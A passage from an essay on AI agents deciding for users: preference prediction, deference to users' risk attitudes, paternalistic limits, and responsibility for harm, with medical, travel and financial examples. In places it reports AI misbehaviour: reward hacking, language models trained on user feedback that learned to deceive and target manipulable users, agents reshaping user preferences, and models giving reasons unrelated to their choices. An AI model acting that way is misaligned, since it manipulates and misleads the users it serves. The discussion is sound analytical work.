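Attitudes to risk may explain some of these errors. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that people who try to follow their partner's wishes may still decide differently because their own attitudes to risk differ. An agent with a preset risk attitude could misjudge its user in the same way.

### Patient preference predictors

A second paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), compared surrogates with a very crude rule. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the situations that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both results are higher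 than the earlier figure of 68%, probably because these situations were easier. Since the rule contains nothing about the individual patient, the surrogates' personal knowledge seems to have improved their predictions very little.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. The model would use a large survey of people's characteristics, values and treatment choices. Rid and Wendler described three possible uses for the estimate. It could inform a discussion between doctors and relatives, serve as a default that a relative could overrule by objecting, or serve as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could override.

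*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor tailored to the individual patient. Developers would further train a language model on the patient's emails, posts, medical records and earlier answers until it could respond as a "digital psychological twin".

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) reported the first test of a machine-learning predictor. Starke and a co-author, Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised version. The study used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third used more information about personal preferences. All three predicted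 more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. The result is encouraging, although 70.6% would be less impressive if most participants had given the same answer.

A language model did about as well with artificial patients built from the answers of people who had had cancer. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of choices between two treatments after seeing 28 earlier choices. After seeing five, it correctly predicted 53%, barely better than chance.

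### Would a perfect predictor respect the patient?

More accurate predictions would not satisfy every critic. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that delivering the right treatment is not the same as respecting a patient's autonomy, though it might honour the patient's identity or spare relatives a burden. In one of his cases, a doctor gives a competent patient a placebo without telling her, reasonably assuming that she would prefer this. If fitting a patient's values were enough to respect her autonomy, the doctor would have done nothing wrong.

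In reply, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that how to respect a patient depends on whether she can still choose. A competent patient's current choice takes priority, so deceiving her is wrong no matter how well the treatment fits her values. When a patient can no longer choose, acting on the values she held respects her more than acting on someone else's view of what is good for her.

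How convincing this is depends on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. If autonomy is sovereignty, the patient has to make the decision, so neither a predictor nor a relative can help. If it is authenticity, the decision has to fit the patient's preferences, so a more accurate predictor is better.

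Other critics care about how a surrogate or a machine reaches the answer. A patient may want people who love her to decide, and object to a formula even if it gives the same result. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* describes this as a higher-order kind of autonomy, concerned with the reasons for a decision. It also raises the problem of "naked statistical evidence", by analogy with the principle that courts should not reach verdicts from correlations alone.

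Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. A model could also give reasons for people to check. It might cite an old email about a friend's father who had had a stroke, in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive like that. Such an email would be good evidence, but somebody has to confirm that it exists and that the model based its prediction on it. The shopping agents that called organic milk innovative show how easily a model can give a reason that has little to do with its choice.

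The most recent objection comes from Marchegiani (2026), who argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's messages contain relevant evidence, the people deciding should read the messages themselves. Training a model on them strips out the date, the recipient and whether the patient was joking. If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from other people and expresses them in the patient's style, so a guess based on other people looks like knowledge of the patient. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that finds relevant passages and shows them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

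This dilemma seems too strict, because evidence comes in degrees. Forty past bookings could together be good evidence of what the traveller would do in Frankfurt, even if no single one shows it. The search tool is still a good model for an agent that has time to ask. If the agent writes only "You would probably refuse", the traveller has little to respond to. If it writes "You turned down a 40-minute connection in March because of your knee", she can reply that her knee is better.

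### Users who can still be asked

The comparison with medicine fails because most users can answer a question. Patient preference predictors are for patients who can't, and Earp and colleagues explicitly reject using them to override anyone who can still decide. The traveller who asked only for prices is more like Annoni's placebo patient than like a patient in a coma.

Still, she uses an agent to avoid making every decision herself. The act, ask or drop rule can take account of how much she wants to be consulted. Let d be how much she minds an action taken without her permission, even when she would have agreed to it. Acting is then worth

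(1 − q)b − qh − d

and asking beats acting when q > (c − d)/h. For the refundable ticket, where h = 5 and c = 1, the agent can act without asking if the chance of refusal is below 20% when d = 0, but only if it is below 10% when d = 0.5. If d is greater than 1, asking is always better than acting, and even perfect predictions make no difference. For most people, d is probably close to zero for an aisle seat and large for a pension or a message sent in their name.

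A developer can avoid much of this problem by letting the user authorize the predictions. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a predictor could draft someone's advance directive, which the person would then edit and approve while still able to. A travel agent could likewise use past bookings to draft a rule such as "Book connections of two hours or more without asking, up to $600". Once the traveller approves the rule, the agent's authority comes from her, and the prediction has only helped to draft it. The draft would have to be short, because people often approve things without reading them.

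An agent's predictions are also easier to check than a hospital's. Hospitals can rarely check theirs because the patient may die, or may recover and no longer remember or share the earlier preference. The traveller can tell the agent the next morning whether it chose correctly, so a developer has less excuse for relying on untested predictions.

### Which preferences should the agent predict?

When a user authorizes an agent to decide as she would, she leaves open which kind of preference it should follow. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Stated preferences are what a person reports, revealed preferences are those that best explain her behaviour, and deep preferences are those that would best satisfy her values and commitments.

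Take again the saver who picks the safe investment every time. Suppose she wants $250,000 at retirement, in today's money, and puts away $4,000 at the end of each year for 30 years. A safe fund grows by 2% a year after inflation, and a riskier one averages 5%. The results would be:

- safe fund: $4,000 × 40.57 ≈ $162,000
- riskier fund, if it earned exactly 5% every year: $4,000 × 66.44 ≈ $266,000

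An agent that followed her revealed preferences would predict her choice correctly all 30 times and leave her about $88,000 short of her target. If it learned from her ratings of each investment, it would eventually offer only safe ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, in which a system does well on a measure without achieving the measure's purpose.

Her stated goal isn't automatically a better guide. She may have typed $250,000 without thinking about what it would take, and the riskier fund could fall sharply just before she retires. Her deep preferences would show which to follow, but Clatterbuck and colleagues set them aside because they are the hardest to elicit. In medicine, Earp and colleagues want to predict a patient's deeper values rather than the choice the patient would actually make. If the choice were predicted instead, a morbid fear of needles could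 rule out a drip for an unconscious patient whose values clearly favoured the treatment.

That example is persuasive partly because the patient can't speak. When the user can speak, an agent that claims to know her deep preferences better than she does could justify almost anything. It is safer to treat the conflict as a reason to ask her. The agent could show the saver that her present choices lead to about $162,000, and that she could reach $250,000 by saving about $6,160 a year, working about 11 years longer, or taking more risk. She could also decide that she doesn't need $250,000.

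### Predictions that change the user

An agent that deals with someone every day can also make its predictions come true by changing her preferences. Suppose the traveller accepts about half of all tight connections, so that even a well-informed forecast is right only half the time. If the agent shows her only long connections for a year, she may get used to them and refuse nine out of ten tight ones. The agent can then predict that she will refuse and be right 90% of the time, although it understands her original preferences no better than before.

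Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Models of AI decision-making usually assume a fixed function that scores each outcome for the user. In the paper's model, the scores depend on the user's current preferences, which the agent's actions can change.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the traveller takes ten trips. While she is cautious, a long connection is worth 4 to her and a tight one −2. If she became relaxed about connections, a long one would still be worth 4 but a tight one would be worth 8. The agent can book long connections and leave her as she is. Or it can book tight ones and praise each bargain, which makes her relaxed after the first trip. The totals depend on whose preferences count:

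| Preferences used to score the trips | Leave her cautious | Make her relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time of each trip | 40 | 70 |
| Those she started with | 40 | −20 |
| Those she ends up with | 40 | 80 |

An agent that learns to maximize her ratings over all ten trips is, roughly, using the top row, so it is rewarded for changing her preferences. Using her original preferences removes that incentive, but it could discourage the agent from telling her something that would change her mind for good reason, such as how rarely passengers miss the connection. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each one either allows unwanted influence or makes the AI system too cautious.

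There is some experimental evidence that training can produce such behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and treat the others normally. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how often models learn to manipulate users in real products.

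A forecast may also sway people without any such training. Earp and colleagues discuss the worry that relatives will find it hard to resist a number that seems to show what the patient wanted. On NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page, the developers of a personalised predictor in Singapore report 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Their tool also shows which values lie behind each suggestion, to help people think through the decision. Giving people that help is a good reason to build the tool, but if participants saw a suggestion before they answered, it may have produced some of the agreement. A developer could measure this effect by hiding the forecast from a random half of users and comparing the two groups' choices.

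### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not use preferences as the target of alignment at all. A preference ranks options but leaves out the values behind the ranking. The saver may choose the safe fund because she dreads poverty, because she has promised money to her children, or because her father always did. These reasons call for different advice even though they lead to the same choice. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale, and theories of rational choice do not determine which preferences are acceptable.

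Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A human travel agent, for example, should mention a risky connection and should not buy anything for a client who has only asked for prices, however sure the agent is of what the client would like.

Such standards explain what went wrong with the $560 ticket better than the traveller's preferences do, since she preferred that ticket. But they don't determine which of the two tickets to buy, because even a travel agent who met every professional standard would need to know how this client feels about 45 minutes in Frankfurt. It seems reasonable for the standards of the role to determine which decisions an agent may make, and for the user's preferences to guide those decisions.

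### What the user gives up

An agent needs information about a person to predict her choices well. One critic of the personalised predictor asks who should have access to a patient's private emails to train it. Earp and colleagues answer that people can give permission in advance and exclude sources such as social media, and that developers can run the model locally so that the data is never sent elsewhere. These measures protect the patient better than they protect the people whose messages are in his inbox. People who give permission to use a record also may not know what a model could infer from it. A traveller who never mentions her health could reveal a heart condition by always choosing long connections and hotels with lifts.

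For many tasks, a few of the user's own similar choices seem to be more useful than a long record of everything else about her, so the long record isn't worth collecting. For example, a travel agent that keeps a traveller's bookings has very little reason to read her diary.

When an agent has little information about a person, it has to rely on her group. Shalowitz and colleagues illustrate their idea with a 70-year-old Native American man who has a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, they write, this is strong evidence that he would too. The percentage is imaginary, but it shows what happens to people who differ from their group. Suppose the man once made a remark that is four times as likely to come from someone who would want the antibiotics. The chance that he wants them rises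 from 10% to only

(0.1 × 4) ÷ (0.1 × 4 + 0.9) ≈ 31%

so the prediction is still that he would refuse. If his group were evenly split, the same remark would raise the chance from 50% to 80%. He needs much stronger evidence to get the treatment he wants because of what other people prefer.

Considering a person's group would lead to fewer mistakes overall than ignoring it. But the mistakes fall mainly on unusual members of the group, who may reasonably resent having to prove that they are different. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but common worries were that it might be biased against minority groups or that someone might use it to deny expensive care.

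A user can share more of her own record so that the prediction relies less on her group's average, but she gives up some privacy. The agent can largely avoid this trade-off by asking her, because her answer about one ticket reveals little else and makes her group's average irrelevant to that purchase.

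## Should the agent take on its user's attitude to risk?

The traveller can let her agent choose connections without asking, but that doesn't settle how much risk it should take for her. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, describes three views on taking risks for someone else. On the deferential view, the agent should adopt her attitude to risk. On the required view, it should adopt some particular attitude, whatever hers is. On the permissive view, it may act on any reasonable attitude.

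Thoma's example is a choice between two medical treatments. With the first, the patient is certain to lose two years of life. With the second, the patient has a 10% chance of losing 18 years and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is 1.8 years. Someone who considers only the average picks the second. Kate squares the probability of the better outcome, so she treats the second as a loss of 18 × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 3.4 years and picks the first. Suppose a relative who agrees with Kate about the odds and the value of each year has to choose for her. On the deferential view, the relative must pick the first treatment. On the permissive view, either is acceptable. On the required view, the answer depends on the standard, which might be to follow the average or to be as cautious as is reasonable.

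Philosophers' intuitions differ. Buchak thinks people who know someone's attitude to risk should defer to it when choosing for them. According to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, Nicholas Makins argues that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes. But Luc Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, because the person choosing has to live with a disaster that happened while they were responsible. Thoma replies that if decision-makers may choose which attitude to risk to apply, it is unclear why they may only choose a more cautious one.

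How people ordinarily choose for others doesn't settle the question either. Thoma cites a meta-analysis which found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose. People are sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and sometimes less. Either they don't think they have to defer to other people's attitudes to risk, or they often fail to.

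### Is caution an end or a means?

Thoma argues that the answer depends largely on what kind of attitude a risk attitude is. The same question arises about the cautious client whose adviser won a wild bet with her savings. She may have valued safety for its own sake, or only as a means to a comfortable retirement. If she valued it for its own sake, the usual reasons for respecting people's goals apply to her caution too.

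If caution is only a means, the case for copying it is weaker. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. Her habit is real, but nobody wrongs her by handing her the other one. A risk attitude might matter more than such a habit, for example as part of someone's character or as a kind of resolution about how to weigh good and bad chances. But Thoma doubts that one person's resolution binds someone else who acts for her. One can also hold that risk attitudes are means and still think others should defer to them, as Buchak does.

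The adviser's bet is a poor test because it was reckless. The client has a complaint whether she values caution for its own sake or only as a means, because an adviser may take only reasonable risks. A better test is a case where an adviser puts a client into a moderate portfolio when she would have picked a conservative one, and the moderate one does well. Many clients would probably still be annoyed, but perhaps only because nobody asked them. If a client would mind even after telling the adviser to use his own judgement, her caution probably matters to her for its own sake.

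Thoma also points out that a cautious person might want somebody bolder to act for her. This suggests that an agent could avoid the dispute by asking "How much risk should I take for you?" instead of "How willing are you to take risks?" A saver who knows that she always picks the safe fund, and regrets it, could then tell the agent to be bolder than she is. If she understood the question, her answer would authorize the agent to take that much risk, whether caution is an end or a means.

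### From full deference to a single profile

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements, from the least developer influence to the most. Here is how each might work for travel:

| Arrangement | What the travel agent does |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | Copies the traveller's attitude, whatever it is |
| Deference with guardrails | Copies it unless it is unreasonable |
| Partly fitted default | Starts from a standard attitude and moves some way towards hers |
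| Fitting to a group | Uses the attitude common among people like her |
| Menu of fixed profiles | Lets her pick a cautious, moderate or bold agent |
| Fixed profile for each context | Takes fewer risks with expensive trips than with cheap ones |
| One fixed profile | Takes the same attitude everywhere |

The order would change if it were based on how much influence the user has, because the traveller can choose from a menu but cannot affect what other women her age prefer.

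Proxy agents belong near the top of the table and preset agents near the bottom. A proxy agent's benefit, control and predictability all depend on how closely it resembles its user. A preset agent's benefit comes from research into which strategies work. Its user has control through her choice of agent, and she can predict what it will do from its record. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest publishing how many flights each travel agent's users miss, how long they spend in airports and what they pay. US rules for 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that employers offer, already require similar disclosure. Plan administrators must give savers the one-, five- and ten-year returns of funds without a fixed rate, beside a market benchmark and in a format that is easy to compare.

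Preset agents have the real advantage of a longer track record. If users of a preset agent miss 5% of their connections, 10,000 trips are enough to measure that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. A traveller with her own proxy agent may have only 20 trips to judge it by, and at the same rate she has a 36% chance of missing no connections in those trips. A developer could still publish how often users reject what their proxy agents do. From that she could learn how well proxy agents fit most users, but not how often she will miss a connection.

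Better measurement would remove Clatterbuck and colleagues' technical reason for preferring preset agents, but a menu might remain attractive anyway. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve, the developer spaces the classes as well as possible, and each user gets the class closest to the best estimate of her attitude. The table shows the average squared error, where treating everybody as typical counts as 1:

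| Reliability of the measurement | Exact fitting | Five classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Even with perfect measurement, five well-chosen classes remove 92% of the error. With a self-report of typical reliability, fitting each user's attitude to risk exactly gains almost nothing over using five classes. The calculation covers only one area of life, so a user who is bold about flights but timid about pensions needs a separate choice for each. But it suggests that having only a few classes is a minor problem, and that giving a user the wrong class is a bigger one.

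The other reasons depend less on measurement, but they don't all support preset agents. The recklessness of some users is a reason for guardrails, but not for taking the choice away from everyone else. Developers risk lawsuits and bad publicity, which gives them a reason to keep control but doesn't show that their control is good for the user. A user might do better with an attitude that isn't her own, but she could choose that attitude herself. If measurement became accurate, these reasons would support deference with guardrails about as well as they support a menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues' remaining reason is that people who act for others don't usually have to match their clients' attitudes to risk, but this is only partly true of financial advisers.

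### What financial advisers do

Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers in the United States to have a reasonable basis for believing that an investment recommendation to an ordinary customer is in her best interest, given a profile that includes her risk tolerance. The EU's MiFID II directive requires advisers and portfolio managers to find out both a client's risk tolerance and her ability to bear losses, and to recommend investments that fit both. A pensioner who enjoys gambling but lives on her savings may have a high risk tolerance but little ability to bear losses.

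These rules require a closer match to the client's attitude to risk than Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest, but not an exact one. An adviser may recommend any of several suitable funds, so the rules are closer to the weak version of the proposal, with extra protection for people who can't afford losses. Firms usually use a questionnaire, which might ask how long the client will leave the money invested and what she would do if it lost a fifth of its value. The firm might then convert her answers into a score and use it to choose one of a few model portfolios.

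The questionnaires may have little effect on what clients own. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, used data on Canadian households and found that advisers put clients into similar portfolios regardless of their risk preferences or stage of life. An adviser's own portfolio predicted the client's well, even after accounting for the client's characteristics. According to Chicago Booth's *Are You Responsible for Your 'Passive' Investments?*, the data came from four large firms and covered 1999 to 2012. Client characteristics and adviser preferences together explained 31% of the variation in how much clients held in shares.

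Some of this uniformity could be sensible. If a questionnaire measures risk tolerance badly, an adviser should give its results little weight, and clients with different scores should end up with fairly similar portfolios. But poor measurement can't explain why stage of life made so little difference, since advisers know their clients' ages. It also can't explain why clients' portfolios resembled the adviser's. In practice, these advisers seem to have followed the permissive view.

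The advisers also led clients to take more risk, which raised their expected returns. But the average client paid more than 2.7% a year in fees, which Foerster and colleagues calculate used up the whole gain from the extra risk. Someone who justifies a bolder agent by its better results therefore has to measure those results after fees.

*Financial Advisors and Risk-Taking* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2018) found that clients became more willing to take financial risks the longer they stayed with an adviser. The paper uses the length of the relationship as a measure of trust. So a proxy agent that copies its user's attitude to risk after five years may partly be copying an attitude it encouraged. The change might be a benefit if a timid saver has learned that markets recover, but a developer paid per trade would have an obvious interest in calling it a benefit.

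### When the agent does not know the user's attitude

An agent may have to act for a new user who hasn't answered any questions. Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, and switch to theirs once we know it.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak thinks it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit of reasonable risk aversion. For an even chance, this means r(0.5) = 1/6. Someone with this attitude who values every dollar equally would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if she could win more than $500.

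The effect on the traveller's ticket is easy to work out if the risk function has the form p^k, which makes k about 2.58. Suppose passengers miss the 45-minute connection 10% of the time and never miss the long one. The $180 saving is worth the risk as long as a missed connection is no worse for her than losing:

- $1,800, if she considers only the average
- about $947, if she squares probabilities, like Kate
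- about $755, at Buchak's limit

An agent that followed Buchak's principle would therefore pay for the long connection for any unknown traveller who would lose $1,000 by being stranded, even if most such travellers would rather have the cheap ticket. This is because the principle is meant to protect the most cautious reasonable person, however many others disagree.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends the principle with the example of a carpool. A driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them without fixing the belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that all of them would have preferred to ride without them.

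Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missed gains are losses too. An overcautious adviser makes a client less likely to lose her savings, but also less likely to get the higher returns she would have chosen to pursue. If the riskier fund earned its average return every year, the saver in the safe fund would miss about $104,000, which would have bought the same things as money she already had. Treating losses as more serious than missed gains is a form of risk aversion, so Buchak's principle partly assumes the caution it recommends.

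This objection seems right when money is at stake. The carpool example is convincing partly because it compares a possible death with a short delay, and nearly everyone would fix the belts whatever their attitude to risk. It would be much less convincing if the repair made all the passengers miss job interviews.

Buchak has also defended the principle as fair to a person's possible future selves, because the worst-off self has the strongest claim. Thoma points out that Buchak needs to explain why this argument stops applying once the decision-maker knows that the person is bold. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else even when its average result is worse. This is easier to justify when every option is bad. If only a long shot could give someone a minimally decent life, the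 safe choice guarantees that she won't have one. Julian Jonker, by contrast, thinks decision-makers have an especially strong reason for caution when they choose for vulnerable people.

Another difficulty is that an agent may have only some evidence of its user's attitude, as it does after the traveller's first four bookings. Buchak's principle allows nothing between the most cautious attitude and hers. A developer could make the agent gradually less cautious as it gathers evidence. Buchak (2026) has since argued for a single framework that covers both known and unknown attitudes.

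In the meantime, a cautious default makes most sense where a loss would be large and the user can easily correct the agent. A traveller who finds her layovers too long will notice on her first trip and change the setting. A saver whose pension is too cautious may not notice for 30 years, so leaving her on the default is much harder to justify.

### One choice or a hundred

A cautious choice can look sensible when it is made once but foolish when an agent repeats it all year. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred. The average gain is $125 per toss (0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $750), not the $250 they report.

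Over 100 tosses, the average gain is $12,500, and the chance of losing money overall is about 7%. The player loses money only if she wins 42 tosses or fewer, since 43 wins bring in $43,000 against losses of $42,750.

Kate's rule gives different answers for one toss and for many. With r(p) = p², the score of any gamble equals the average of the worse of two independent attempts at it, which makes the scores easy to calculate:

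| Number of tosses | Average gain | Chance of an overall loss | Kate's score for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 | 50% | −$312.50 |
| 16 | $2,000 | 23% | $41 |
| 100 | $12,500 | 7% | about $7,570 |

Kate should refuse a single toss and accept any set of 16 or more. An agent that applied her rule to each toss separately would refuse all 100, turning down a package that she values at more than $7,500. To copy her attitude properly, an agent would therefore have to make small, frequent choices almost as if only the average outcome mattered.

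This depends on the tosses being independent. If all 100 bets depend on the same coin toss, or the same stock market, she either wins $100,000 or loses $75,000, and her score is −$31,250. She also needs enough money to keep playing. Someone with $1,500 has a 25% chance of losing everything in the first two tosses.

The right approach is less clear when the repeated choices belong to different people. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An AI agent might stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, or for the developer or regulator who controls thousands of such choices at once. In one of her examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue,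 and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral. But the same choice looks unreasonable to a developer setting a policy for 100 such cases, because always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the risk saves 150 on average and has only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100.

The argument weakens when the averages are close. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three, which averages 1.02 lives saved, compared with 1 for the certain rescue. But over 100 cases, the risky policy has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people. That chance falls to 5% only with around 14,000 independent cases. Unlike a local ambulance service, a large developer may well have that many.

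The case for aggregating also looks weaker when each person bears her own loss. If 100 users each take one of the $1,000 coin tosses, the developer can be 93% sure that they will gain as a group. But about 50 of them will lose $750 each, and the winners won't compensate them. Thoma accepts that a cautious person would have no reason to endorse a risk-neutral policy in cases like these, since it improves the total without improving her own odds.

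An example from Mogensen shows how much totals can hide. Two users both follow the Allais pattern, so they prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble, but prefer a small chance of $5 million to a slightly larger chance of $1 million. Their agent draws one of 100 tickets and can use either of two plans:

| Ticket | Plan 1: first user / second user | Plan 2: first user / second user | Total under either plan |
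|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million / $0 | $0 / $1 million | $1 million |
| 2–11 | $1 million / $5 million | $5 million / $1 million | $6 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million / $0 | $1 million / $0 | $1 million |

Both users prefer Plan 1, which gives the first a sure $1 million and the second a chance of $5 million. But whichever ticket comes up, their combined winnings are the same under either plan, so a developer who looked only at totals would have no reason to choose Plan 1. For decisions that affect only the user, this is a good reason to add up the results of that user's choices over time without combining them with other people's results. Decisions that put other people in danger raise separate questions about what an agent owes them.

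### Limits for the user's own good

Guardrails can still be criticized as paternalistic. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an account that defines paternalism as interfering with someone's autonomy, without their consent, in the belief that it will benefit them. They imagine an investment agent that puts all its user's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrency, and ask whether a responsible developer could offer it.

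There are serious reasons to leave the decision to the user. She knows better than the developer what she could live without. Reasonable people also disagree about how much risk is worth taking, and Thoma suggests that companies and governments could stay neutral by letting individuals adjust their own agents. Thoma notes that a limit is paternalistic only if the decision belongs to the user, but decisions about a user's own savings generally do.

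A developer can reply that declining to help is different from interfering. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all her money into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to place the order. Likewise, a user whose agent refuses can usually buy the coins herself. This reply holds only while she has that option. If a handful of companies supply nearly all agents and set the same limits, and markets become too fast for people to trade by hand, refusing to help her will be close to forbidding the purchase.

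Developers also have a reason to set limits too low. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite work showing that the law is more likely to compensate people for actual losses than for missed chances to gain. A company may therefore be sued if its agent loses a client's savings, but hardly ever if the agent invests so cautiously that the client retires poor. The company can say that a limit protects the user when the limit mainly protects the company itself.

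Some safeguards interfere less than a ban. The agent could tell the user the chance of losing everything, wait a day, and go ahead if she repeats the order. It could also let her set a limit in advance, as some gamblers do, and then refuse to lift it during a losing streak. She would have consented to that limit. If the agent imposes limits without asking, its developer could ask the users it stopped, some months later, whether they are glad it did.

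## Who is responsible for the agent's risks, and what is owed to other people?

So far, only the traveller has suffered when her agent's gambles failed. Suppose instead that an agent drives her to the airport and hits a cyclist. The cyclist never agreed to anyone's attitude to risk, and he will want to know who is responsible for his injuries.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for harm done by an autonomous machine. As Clatterbuck and colleagues present it, his argument works by elimination. The responsible party must be the machine's developer, its user or the machine itself. The developer and the user often can't control what the machine does, because it is autonomous, and blaming the machine makes no sense. The result is a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for the harm but nobody is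 a suitable candidate. A gap can also be partial, when several people deserve some blame but less than the harm seems to call for.

Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that machines usually act together with people, and that the people who supervise them are responsible. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult watches and would give orders if necessary, so the adult deserves most of the blame.

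He applies this to two crashes from 2016. A Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed. If the driver had been told to watch the road and take over, it could make sense to hold him accountable. A Google car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that the bus would give way. If the person inside had no way to supervise, and Google monitored and updated the car, then Google was at least partly responsible, as it accepted at the time.

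### The 2018 Uber crash

In a later crash, the supervisor had much less chance to prevent the harm. An Uber test car was driving itself at night in March 2018 when it killed a pedestrian crossing the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to supervise. Clatterbuck and colleagues reconstruct the last few seconds from press reports. The distances below assume a constant 39 mph, the car's speed just before impact.

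| Time before impact | What happened | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system registered a vehicle ahead but gave no alert | 98 m |
| 2.6 seconds | It reclassified the object as a bicycle | 45 m |
| 1.5 seconds | It changed the label to "other", then back to "bicycle" | 26 m |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert | 3.5 m |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took the wheel | 0.3 m |

A car at that speed needs about 22 metres of hard braking to stop on a dry road. An alert 5.6 seconds before impact would have given Vasquez plenty of time, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help.

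Vasquez could still have watched the road, and some reports found that she could have stopped in time. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US crashes, found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone. Vasquez says she was only listening to a show on her own phone, and was looking at a work phone because Uber had told her to monitor a chat channel. Uber says drivers were supposed to check the channel only when they weren't driving. She also thought an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it. The board found that this system would probably have prevented the crash.

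Vasquez had completed the route more than 70 times. People who watch a machine that seldom fails tend to stop paying attention, which investigators call automation complacency. The board's chair also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". But prosecutors charged only Vasquez. She was originally charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to a lesser crime in a deal that spared her prison, so her plea is weak evidence that she was to blame.

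Nyholm's reply works in this case only if "supervisor" means more than the person in the seat. Uber decided what Vasquez could see, what else she had to do and how long she would have to react, so Uber seems to bear most of the responsibility. A partial responsibility gap may still remain. Separate decisions disabled the brakes, delayed hard braking by a second, and left a single employee to watch both the road and the chat channel, and perhaps nobody who made one of them deserves blame in proportion to a death.

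An AI agent can show its user an approval button seconds before a fare expires, leaving her little time to consider it. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to seek approval this way to avoid liability, and say an approval is genuine only if the user has enough information and attention to give it. An agent's speed makes genuine approval harder, and *Governing AI Agents* questions whether ordinary monitoring will work for agents that act very quickly and for reasons people can't interpret.

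### Does a closer fit move responsibility to the user?

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if agents come to match their users very accurately, people may treat them as genuine proxies and hold developers less responsible for what the agents do. They expect this to reduce developers' legal liability but not their moral responsibility or the damage to their reputation.

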